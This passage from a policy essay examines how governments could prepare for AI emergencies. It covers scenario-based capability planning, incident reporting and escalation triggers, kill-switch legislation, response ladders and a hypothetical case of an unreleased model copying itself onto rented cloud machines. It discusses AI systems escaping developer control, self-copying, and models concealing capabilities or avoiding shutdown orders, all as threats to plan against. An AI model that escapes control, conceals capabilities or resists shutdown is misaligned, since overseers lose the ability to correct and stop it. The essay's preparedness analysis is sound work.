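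In the 1990s, American planners often tested their forces against a standard war that allowed plenty of time to deploy. Davis describes an analysis that varied the warning time and the enemy's strength. American forces did well in the standard case but failed if the war started with little warning. A fairly small force that could arrive quickly with precision weapons would have given them a chance in many more of the possible wars. Planners who checked only the standard case would have thought this force a poor purchase, because existing forces could already win that war.

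The Pentagon adopted this approach in 2001 under the name capability-based planning. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) gives the standard definition. Planners look for capabilities that would suit a wide range of challenges, instead of building forces for one enemy and one war, and they work within a budget that forces them to choose. In an example with made-up numbers, Davis compared a $50 million package of small bombs, which raised a force's overall score from 5.0 to 6.2, with a $2 billion package of communications and surveillance equipment, which raised it to 7.0. A secretary of defense with limited money would still probably buy the bombs first.

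The Pentagon had trouble following this advice. According to Davis's later review, some early users refused to discuss particular adversaries, and they often never narrowed their plans to what they could afford. This is a standing weakness of the method, because almost any capability helps in some future, and planners who do not have to consider cost can justify nearly everything.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, extended the approach to problems such as sustainable development. In their version, called robust decision making, analysts test a proposed strategy against a very large number of computer-generated futures, find out what the failures have in common, and revise the strategy. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) applies the method to the mix of bombs and missiles that US aircraft carry, using thousands of possible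 twenty-year sequences of wars. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes how the seven US states that share the Colorado River worked together, using the method to look for ways to reduce the risk of water shortages.

Dutch flood policy shows how a government can use these ideas over decades. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. In 2008 a government commission suggested raising the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a dam, by up to 1.5 meters, so that its water could still drain into a higher sea without pumping. This would have required expensive work around the whole lake to prepare for a rise in sea level that might come much later. The government decided instead to keep the average winter level unchanged until 2050, add pumps to the dam, and leave open the option of a smaller increase afterward. Officials review the wider flood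 program every six years against new measurements of the sea and rivers. Analysts use the term "signposts" for measurements that would prompt a change of plan.

The Dutch have two advantages that AI planners lack. The sea rises slowly enough that a review every six years catches most surprises, and everyone agrees on how to measure the rise.

### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

The US government tried capability-based planning for civil emergencies after the attacks of September 2001. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, and the Department of Homeland Security worked out what police, firefighters, hospitals and others would have to do in each. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, officials listed more than 1,600 tasks, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped them into 36 "target capabilities",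 such as giving an entire population preventive medicine in time.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, were missing. Officials said the council had left out events for which the country already had well-tested responses. They also said they had not ranked the scenarios by risk because the list only needed to cover the range of things responders might have to do. Some state and local officials doubted that such a list was a sound basis for planning.

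The officials' defense was partly right. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful for natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorism, since search and rescue is much the same after a bomb or an earthquake. Prevention differed most, because every capability in that category concerned terrorism. The emphasis on terrorism was clearer in the funding. DHS had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion in four years, mostly to prepare for terrorism, and local responders complained that they needed equipment for the emergencies they saw more often. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that DHS had agreed only that year to shift its focus toward all hazards, although President Bush had ordered an all-hazards approach in 2003.

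Hurricane Katrina struck less than three weeks after GAO released its report, and most of New Orleans flooded when the levees failed. The list's focus on terrorism cannot fully explain the poor response, because a major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios. Including it on the list did not provide buses or boats. But leaving out floods on the grounds that the country knew how to handle them looks like a mistake in hindsight.

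American law now requires any national planning scenarios to cover all kinds of hazards and reflect their relative risk, according to PolicyRisk's statutory summary, *National Planning Scenarios*. Officials have also changed how they choose scenarios. For FEMA's *2019 National THIRA*, an assessment of national threats and the capabilities needed to address them, officials started with 59 threats and hazards and consulted experts to pick nine scenarios, both natural and human-caused, that would test the country hardest.

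Finding out whether the country had the capabilities took much longer than listing them. Five years after the first list, GAO's *FEMA Has Made Limited Progress* (2010) examined the system for measuring them. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that federal grants had helped build some capabilities but gaps remained.

### Building a table of AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating the mistake with the 15 scenarios, so they chose theirs by a published rule. They began with four dangers, and for each one they asked three yes-or-no questions:

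| Danger | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorized to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological attack or accident involving AI | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorized? Do only a few actors have access? |
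| Cyberattack or accident involving AI | Does anyone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so each danger could have eight scenarios. Where several published scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe. The paper gives both 28 and 29 as the total number of scenarios in their collection. Anyone can see which combinations the collection covers and argue about the questions, which was much harder with the Homeland Security Council's list.

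They then listed 65 government capabilities, each a combination of an action and its target. For example, one is containing AI systems that are already in use, and another is containing the computing power they run on. For every pairing of a capability and a scenario, a rater would answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
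- **Deployable:** could a reasonably competent government put it to use in time without having prepared for it?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. An effectiveness score of 1 means the capability would make no noticeable difference, and a 3 means it would change the course of the crisis. A side-effects score of 1 means the only downside would be the money and effort the government spends. A 3 means lasting harm, or harm to people who were in little danger from the original crisis.

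Timing affects these scores, so raters divide each scenario into a series of moments. They score the capability as if officials used it at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. For the question about preparation, they allow the government more time, until delay would make the action less effective or more harmful.

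### A worked example of the no-regret rule

A government needs a decision rule to choose what to buy from the completed table. Mengesha and colleagues mainly use a "no-regret" rule. A capability passes a scenario if it is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Its overall score is the share of scenarios in the collection that it passes.

In an invented example with four scenarios, the ability to order a cloud company to switch off particular machines could be used in all four.

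| Invented scenario | Effectiveness | Side effects | Necessary? | Passes no-regret rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself to rented machines | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals attack hospitals using an AI system on a cloud service | 2 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| A faulty AI system is running the power grid, which fails if the machines go off | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |

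The capability passes in two of four scenarios, so its score is 0.5. The power-grid scenario fails under the rule because the government would have blacked out the country to stop the faulty system. If a planner had averaged effectiveness and side effects, the scenario could easily have received a respectable mark, since the action does stop the system.

The score depends on the rule used to count scenarios. If planners count only those in which the capability changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects, just the first qualifies and the score is 0.25. If they count those in which it is effective and has no substitute, the score is 0.5 again, but a different pair qualifies, the first and the last.

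The "no-regret" rule is weaker than its name suggests, since the capability in the example would do great harm in one scenario and still score 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor used the same term for policies that would help however AI develops, which is a much stricter test. However, a government with the power to switch machines off does not have to use it, so the harm in the power-grid case is as much a reason to limit that power carefully as a reason not to have it.

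### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. They did the rating themselves because they had no panel of outside experts. They describe the results as illustrations and put little weight on the particular ranking, so the findings are best read as hypotheses.

Twelve of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation before the crisis. The shortage was worst for loss of control and concentration of power. Hospitals, laboratories and security agencies could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber emergencies. This seems plausible and matches the experience of the officials in crisis exercises, who knew how to strengthen defenses but not how to shut down a fleet of machines.

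In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If that is right, a government with six of them might be hardly better off than one with none. The no-regret rule doesn't account for this because it scores capabilities one at a time. Buying the highest scorer each year would be a reasonable way to prepare for biological emergencies, where few capabilities were indispensable, but it could leave a country without a workable response to loss of control for a decade.

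One scenario, about winning a race to AGI, had no indispensable capability. Either the list of capabilities is missing something, or emergency response is the wrong tool for that problem. Many people in Congress and the Pentagon worry about this race, so it would be worth finding out which is true.

Coordinating government bodies and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or second under almost every decision rule. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government might start on these before deciding how much risk to accept. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. All the rules require a capability to be effective, so they were likely to favor some of the same ones. The scoring instructions also favor coordination, because they tell raters to assume that whatever a capability relies on is missing but whatever it leads to is in place. Coordination comes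 early in a response, so raters score it as if the people being coordinated already had the powers and equipment they need.

The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, coordinating government bodies passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32 percent, the highest score. A government that spent its whole budget on coordination might therefore still be unable to stop a crisis.

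More raters would help, because a full table has about 1,800 pairings of capabilities and scenarios, each needing up to five judgments, so a single rater could have to make about 9,000. Mengesha and colleagues also tried language models as raters, but say users should check them against human experts before relying on them at scale. Even a full table would show only which capabilities a government needs, and officials would have to find out separately which ones their country already has.

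The method also has no rule for when to act. It could show a government that it should be able to cut off computing power, but not whether to start hiring engineers this year or wait for some development in AI. Mengesha and colleagues left out such a rule on purpose, and suggest reviewing the scenarios at agreed signposts, as the Dutch do. Signposts are harder to use with AI because a model might pass one before the government has finished hiring.

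### Do equal weights hide a forecast?

The strongest objection to the method is that planners cannot avoid relying on probabilities. If they count every scenario equally, their choice of scenarios becomes an implicit forecast. Under a simple count of the 15 American scenarios, a capability useful only against terrorism would have scored 80 percent, and one useful only in natural disasters would have scored 20 percent. This is equivalent to assuming that terrorism was four times as likely, though no official had to make that claim.

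Mengesha and colleagues accept that equal weighting is "a stance and not neutrality". Their own collection of scenarios tilts noticeably. When they compared it with the five worlds in Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030*, every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but the collection as a whole was only 14 percent compatible with "Slow Burn". A planner who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread gradually would therefore find most of the collection irrelevant.

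The collection also favors sudden emergencies, because Mengesha and colleagues looked for dangers with clear triggers or tangible harm where they could. That makes sense for crisis response, but mass layoffs are not among the four dangers. A system that could get unemployment pay to millions of people within a week would probably score close to zero, though it might be one of the most useful things a government could build.

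They argue that adding weights would bring back the disagreement about likelihood that the method exists to avoid. This is a fair objection to any single set of weights, but planners can try several. In the invented example, the power to switch off machines scores 0.5 when the scenarios count equally. If planners give a 70 percent weight to the AI system that copies itself and 10 percent to each of the others, the score rises to 0.8. If they instead give the 70 percent to the faulty system in the power grid, it falls to 0.2. Because the score depends so heavily on the forecast, officials would know to study how many vital services rely on those machines before giving anyone the power.

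A capability that ranked near the top under every reasonable set of weights would be a much safer purchase. Davis recommended a similar check in 2002, looking for investments that still rank highly when people vary their judgments about what matters. Doing this for AI would take little extra work, because nearly all the effort goes into the ratings and a computer can redo the ranking in moments.

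Likelihood is even harder to ignore when officials divide up money. GAO criticized DHS, arguing that it could not sensibly choose which gaps to fill first without considering how likely each disaster was and how much damage it would do. A town in Kansas and a port in California need many of the same capabilities, but the port needs more earthquake equipment. For AI, a government could use many scenarios to decide which capabilities it needs, then use rough, openly disputed estimates of likelihood to decide how much of each to buy.

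## What would a plan for an AI crisis contain?

A government with the right capabilities still has to settle who finds out about a crisis, who decides what to do, and under what law. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to answer these questions for the United States in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They wrote three scenarios: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how federal officials would notice and what they could do. They also noted that AI was absent from the government's National Preparedness Report.

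Later proposals have filled in parts of that outline, but their authors wrote them separately and they do not always fit together.

### Detection and reporting

The company that built a model will often know about a problem before any official does. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that detecting a loss of control depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

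Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to have its own sources of information about AI companies. Officials would regularly interview employees, staff a hotline with people trained to recognize an AI emergency, and place inspectors inside the companies, as federal regulators do at nuclear power plants. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A hotline would fix that at little cost. The nuclear inspection system is harder to copy, because a nuclear inspector can compare a reactor with the terms of its license, and American AI companies do not have licenses. But few companies train leading models, so a small team could cover them all.

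*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed legal requirements for AI companies, modeled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Before releasing a leading model, a company would write a "national security case", an argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for each of the smaller claims it rests on. One claim might be that the model cannot help people without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

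Under this definition, companies would have to report even if nobody had been hurt, which is an improvement on most existing laws. But companies would write the claims themselves, and a vague claim is hard to weaken, so the agency would need the power to reject a poorly written case. The agency might also receive a great many reports, since a new academic paper could weaken a claim. More importantly, Ortega's duty covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were still in testing.

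In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. A month later he cosponsored another bill, which would have companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. If both passed unchanged, a company might have to report the same incident to two departments, and only Homeland Security could order a shutdown.

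### The trigger

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of a shared definition of loss of control that policymakers can use. Similarly, Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues noted in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (2022) that a major cyberattack is hard to tell from an everyday one in its early stages.

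*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, arranged as a flowchart. An official first checks whether the event is in scope, then whether it is on a short list of threats that call for immediate escalation. If it is not on the list, the official considers how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could become irreversible. The result is escalation, an alert to other countries, or no action.

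Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and variations of them, and found three common faults in how laws define incidents. One is that some laws require confirmed harm. A company whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are stolen cannot see what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate immediately if someone steals the weights of a model that could do serious damage, if a system evades its developer's control, or if a model gives someone expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction.

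Other rules assess each incident separately and miss patterns, such as many small cases of manipulation involving the same model. Some use legal terms that nobody can apply quickly. The EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, includes an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights", and a court could take years to decide whether one had occurred.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran cosponsored in July, combines triggers based on harm, such as at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, with triggers based on a model's behavior, such as trying to conceal its capabilities or avoid a shutdown order. Harm is easier to measure, but by the time it reaches that level the emergency is well under way. Triggers based on behavior give earlier warning, but models have shown milder versions of such behavior in laboratory tests, and a secretary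 of homeland security could not treat every such result as an emergency.

A plan could set a low threshold for convening officials and a much higher one for compelling a company to act. A false alarm at the low threshold leads only to a telephone call, but duty officers who receive many false alarms will be slow to react to the next incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes seven warning signs for organizations to watch, and recommends that technical staff and executives agree in advance on the response to each threshold.

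### The lead official

Wasil and colleagues recommended a permanent emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. They cited the White House's pandemic office as an example. That office reportedly had almost no staff by mid-2025, so creating a unit by law does not ensure that it will be staffed.

Government AI safety institutes, which test models, are another candidate. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the British foreign policy think tank Chatham House, recommends making them the trusted technical authorities in a crisis, but acknowledges that politicians would have to settle rivalries with other agencies and secure the institutes' funding. Companies often give these institutes access to their models voluntarily, and might share less with an institute that could order a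 shutdown. It therefore seems better for the institute to advise and for a minister or senior official to decide.

The right leader also depends on the cause. The police would normally lead if someone stole a model, but there may be no crime to investigate if the model copied itself. It may take officials days to find out which happened. A plan could name one person to lead for the first 24 hours whatever the cause, and set out who takes over once investigators know more. The first leader would need the power to assign work to other departments, which the American health department discovered it lacked during Crimson Contagion.

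### Legal authority

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that Britain's government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Its report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, follows the country's approach to biological threats and has four objectives: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary on the law firm Burges Salmon's website, the recommended powers would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would have to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

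Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might pull levers in a crisis and find them "not really attached to anything". Shane also presented the 34 proposals as a way for a country with little influence over AI companies to prepare for dangerous models it cannot prevent.

Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act, though it has never been used on an AI company. Jurisdiction is a bigger problem, because a British order could shut down machines in British data centers and block British customers' access, but it could not stop a copy of the model running in Virginia. Blocking access would also hurt the British businesses and hospitals that use the model, possibly more than the incident itself.

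The United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI companies but no law written for an AI crisis. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Officials could start by limiting what a model can do or who can use it. Companies that ignored a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A British MP, writing for PoliticsHome, has proposed a similar power as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

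The most useful clause may be the one requiring companies to build the technical means to carry out an order, because officials cannot improvise a way to shut down a model. But the bill is aimed at model developers. If a copy is running on computers that the developer does not control, the order has to go to the owner of those computers.

### Courses of action

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, such as several trading systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow, breaking the connection should end the trouble. This calls for an automatic halt with a preset trigger, like the rule that pauses trading on American stock exchanges for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7 percent in a day. If the AI system is working against them,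 officials would escalate in deliberate steps, each needing higher authorization than the last and staying in force until they had verified that the threat was over.

| Severity | Automatic halts for accidents | Deliberate escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data center affected | Off switches, limits on a system's speed, pauses until a person approves | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
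| Class 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems, divided networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with help from other countries |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

Governments could set up many of the automatic halts now with little political opposition, because power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. The escalation ladder is harder to set up, since officials have to agree in peacetime on who may order very harmful measures. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that officials should choose a response only when the damage from the incident is at least roughly as great as the damage from the response. In the first hours, this rule would tend to favor waiting, because officials would have a fairly reliable estimate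 of the harm from a response such as a blackout but could only guess at the harm from the incident.

The scheme also depends on recognizing which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how. Officials who mistook an adversary for an accident would switch everything back on too early, while those who mistook an accident for an adversary would leave networks down for weeks unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher also recommends that a broken halt mechanism default to disconnection, which is right for a trading system but could be dangerous for software that manages a hospital's oxygen supply.

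Even basic terms can have different meanings. Chatham House uses "circuit breaker" for a control inside a single model that activates when the model is about to produce something dangerous, while Gruetzemacher uses it for a halt that might cover all of a country's data centers. A minister who approved a "circuit breaker" could therefore get a different measure from the one intended.

Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three last resorts against a hostile AI system that had already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools that would hunt the system or compete with it for computing power. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult, and Vermeer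 was unsure that the competing software could keep up. The pulse and the shutdown would themselves be disasters, and the tools do not yet exist. Because these options are so poor, most planning effort should go into the early, local steps.

### Expert staff

Players in RAND's crisis exercises wanted experts who could examine an unfamiliar model within days, but most such people work outside government. LawAI, a legal research institute, found that even fast-track federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest clearances can take six months to more than a year. Many AI experts in the US cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens.

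Each of the three most promising hiring routes has a catch:

- Agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost, but not from for-profit companies, which employ many of the relevant experts.
- They can appoint temporary experts and consultants from companies, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost with the expert's employer, and federal pay is far below what AI companies offer.

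Many candidates also own shares or options in AI companies. They would have to consider selling them and accepting limits on their later work for a few weeks in government.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together and can be on duty within days. Its cheaper proposals include an inventory of the experts agencies already employ and contracts that keep outside specialists on retainer. The reserve corps makes the most sense of the six proposals, but some members could have conflicts of interest. In a crisis that began at one AI company, some of the best-qualified reservists would be that company's employees. The company would need them urgently, and outsiders would distrust their judgment of it. Reservists from its competitors would have a different conflict. The corps would therefore need many university and nonprofit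 researchers, even if they had less recent experience with the largest models.

Until something like this exists, planners should assume that no extra staff will arrive in the first week. The first response would come from the few specialists already in government and from the companies' engineers.

### What to tell the public

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, affected more than a third of hospital and health trusts in Britain's National Health Service. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough, according to Chatham House. This was reasonable, but it added to the disruption. An early message to organizations can be very short, covering which systems to disconnect, which to leave running, and when to expect the next message.

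Chatham House recommends that governments practice explaining a crisis to the public as a shared international threat, and investigate its causes jointly so that several of them can announce the same findings. The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 shows why an agreed account helps. But officials who settle on an explanation early may have to withdraw it, and dramatic language can lead people to accept measures that the facts do not justify. A safer first statement would separate what officials know from what they are still checking. It would also come from an official instead of the company involved, because much of the public distrusts AI companies' leaders.

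Investigators sometimes have a good reason to keep a theft secret, because a thief who learns that the police have found one stolen copy of an AI model may hide the others. A plan should specify who can delay an announcement and for how long. Otherwise, the delay will tend to last until a journalist reports the theft.

### Contact with other governments

Chatham House compared how governments worked together in three earlier crises. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had legal powers, expert staff and regular contact, so they could coordinate emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts quickly. Afterward the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the stronger Financial Stability Board.

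WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Security companies and the government's new National Cyber Security Centre led the British response together, and experts shared information through informal contacts. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain. The attack led to reforms in Britain but to very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020, but it could not enforce anything, and governments acted separately.

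Chatham House concludes from three cases that cooperation works best when institutions already exist, the cause is clear, someone has recognized authority, and the harm affects all the major powers alike. That is too few cases to show which condition mattered most. It is also doubtful that the financial crisis harmed all the major powers alike, since China's economy still grew by about 9 percent in 2009. The advice to prepare institutions beforehand is better supported, because governments did not improvise new ones during the emergency in any of the three cases.

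An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic more than the banking collapse. Its origin might be disputed, and other countries might blame the government whose company built the system. To prepare for this, Chatham House suggests drafting agreements that governments can adopt when the politics allow. For example, a proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. Chatham House also proposes drawing teams of technical experts from allied countries, because these countries already share intelligence, and basing the teams in the network of AI safety institutes.

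Gomez and colleagues' criteria would help governments decide when to call. If a dozen governments used the same flowchart, an alert from one would mean roughly the same thing to the others, though each could respond under its own law. Companies could not supply all the necessary information. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media monitors detected the Russian-linked Pravda and Doppelgänger influence campaigns, but none of the AI developers' systems showed signs of them. Trends across several companies' models also can't be seen unless the companies share data in a common format.

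The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but little is public about who would answer it or what either side has promised to report. The obvious model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, but a hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Regular test messages between technical staff would make it less likely that a message goes unanswered, and would give both sides practice in describing an AI incident in words that translate.

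Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover more countries. The government plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Chatham House thinks large gatherings like the G20 are too slow to manage an emergency but useful for agreeing on terms and limits beforehand. The compact would help crisis planning most if its disclosure section named a contact in each country and set a deadline, because Australia would not have learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal any sooner under broad principles alone.

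### Recovery

Officials should check systems before fully restoring them, even when an incident seems to be over. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the harm, from making sure the threat will not return, and recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. The longer this takes, the more harm the response itself does. Supply chains depend so heavily on digital systems that an interruption of several days could cause shortages, and a long power failure would threaten people on medical equipment.

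A plan would include reserves of food, medicine and backup power. These reserves make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they know the country can get through it. RAND researchers argue that resilience could also decide long-term competition, since a country that adopts AI later but handles its failures better might overtake the early leader. Gruetzemacher considers such measures politically easier than slowing AI development. He is probably right, but he also reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

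The final task is to learn what went wrong. Under Ortega's proposal, a government agency could examine the model and the company's records, then require every relevant developer to correct the same weakness. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Ortega would give both jobs to one agency. This would be faster, but it would leave nobody responsible for asking whether the agency's own rules had contributed to the accident.

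### An unreleased model on rented computers

Suppose an American AI company has trained a model but not released it, and a copy is now running on rented computers elsewhere. The laws that apply to this hypothetical case are real, as are their limits.

On Saturday at 6 a.m., the fraud team at a large cloud company sees that a customer, an Ohio maker of booking software for dentists, has spent $60,000 renting AI chips since Thursday. The customer says it ordered nothing. No government agency could have noticed. Cloud companies watch for unpaid bills and hijacked accounts, but they generally don't inspect what their customers are running.

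By 7 a.m. the cloud company could lawfully have stopped the machines without asking anyone, because its contracts let it suspend a hijacked account. But suspending the whole account would also take down the booking software, and several hundred dental clinics would lose their Monday appointments. Turning off the machines would erase their working memory, which may be the best evidence of what the program was doing. A well-prepared team avoids both problems by cutting the machines off from the network, leaving them running, copying their disks and memory, and letting the booking software continue on separate machines.

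At 9 a.m. engineers find the files of a very large AI model that doesn't match any public model. They have weekend numbers for the security teams at three AI companies and call all three. One team compares a digital fingerprint of the files with those of its own models and recognizes one it has not released.

The AI company now has to decide whether to tell the government. California's law requires it to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury. Europe's voluntary code allows five days to report a serious security breach, and lawyers could dispute whether the duties behind it cover an unreleased model. Ortega's 24-hour rule would not apply either. The company calls the FBI at 11 a.m. anyway, partly because it wants help.

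The FBI agent on duty asks who stole the model, but the company doesn't know whether a hacker took it, an employee copied it, or the model copied itself during a test. The FBI is responsible if it was a theft, but no published American plan clearly assigns responsibility if it wasn't. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, officials would not have to settle this first, because a stolen dangerous model and one outside its developer's control would both justify immediate escalation. Without such a rule, officials spend the early afternoon on a conference call about whether the event is a cyber incident.

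By 2 p.m. payment records point to two more providers. One, a small company in Texas, refuses to act because its customer has paid and it fears a lawsuit. The AI company cannot force it to act, and an order to the AI company under the Kill Switch Act would not bind the provider. Prosecutors can ask a judge for a warrant to seize the machines, which could take a few hours if someone has drafted the application in advance. The FBI has acted remotely on other people's computers before. In April 2021, with a court's permission, it removed hackers' software from hundreds of email servers in the United States, about six weeks after the public first learned of the attacks.

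The other provider is in the Netherlands, where American officials have no authority to shut down its machines. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members keep a contact on duty at all hours. The convention's emergency procedures mainly concern preserving and obtaining evidence, so the Dutch police would have to stop the machines under Dutch law. The hijacked payment account probably gives them grounds to do so. It is 5 p.m. in Washington and 11 p.m. in Amsterdam, and the answer depends on whether the officer on duty has heard of a request like this one.

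In the evening someone proposes cutting off the large cloud company's whole Virginia region in case there are more copies of the model there. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centers in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging services and government websites in several countries for about 15 hours. The lead official says no, because nobody has been hurt so far and there is no sign of a copy in Virginia. If there were evidence that the model was attacking hospitals from there, the official might reasonably say yes, but would want to know beforehand which hospitals also depended on the region.

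At 9 p.m. officials discuss whether to use the new channel to Beijing. A warning would help if Chinese networks came under attack and China suspected the American government. But it would also reveal that an American company had lost control of its best model, possibly to Chinese hackers. Officials could send a brief message saying that an American system may be operating without authorization and that the government is stopping it. This would disclose little and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Britain and the Netherlands would get the technical details.

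By 6 a.m. on Sunday, all known copies of the AI system have been shut down. The AI company wants to resume testing on Monday, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The plan needs to say in advance what evidence would end the emergency, such as a month of checks by the large cloud companies with nothing found. Otherwise, the lead official will have to negotiate this with a company that is losing money every day.

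## Who should hold emergency powers over AI?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and the same day the company switched off its two strongest models for all customers worldwide. Congress has never given any official a clear power to shut down an AI model, so the department relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Several other laws could apply to AI companies or data centers in an emergency, but lawmakers wrote all of them for other purposes.

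| Law | What it allows | Trigger | What courts have not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first, making companies accept them, rationing goods and services | The president judges it necessary for national defense | Whether it can force a company to make a new product, or to stop offering one |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Whether a model's answers are exempt "informational materials" |
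| US export controls | Requiring a license before foreigners get controlled technology | A letter to one company is enough | Whether answering a prompt is an export |
| State disaster laws | Suspending regulations, restricting movement, taking property | A governor declares a disaster, often including "man-made" ones | Whether a governor can close a data center that serves other states |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Temporary regulations on almost any subject | Threatened serious damage, urgency, and a gap in ordinary law | Nearly everything, since ministers have never used these powers |

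### What the existing laws could do

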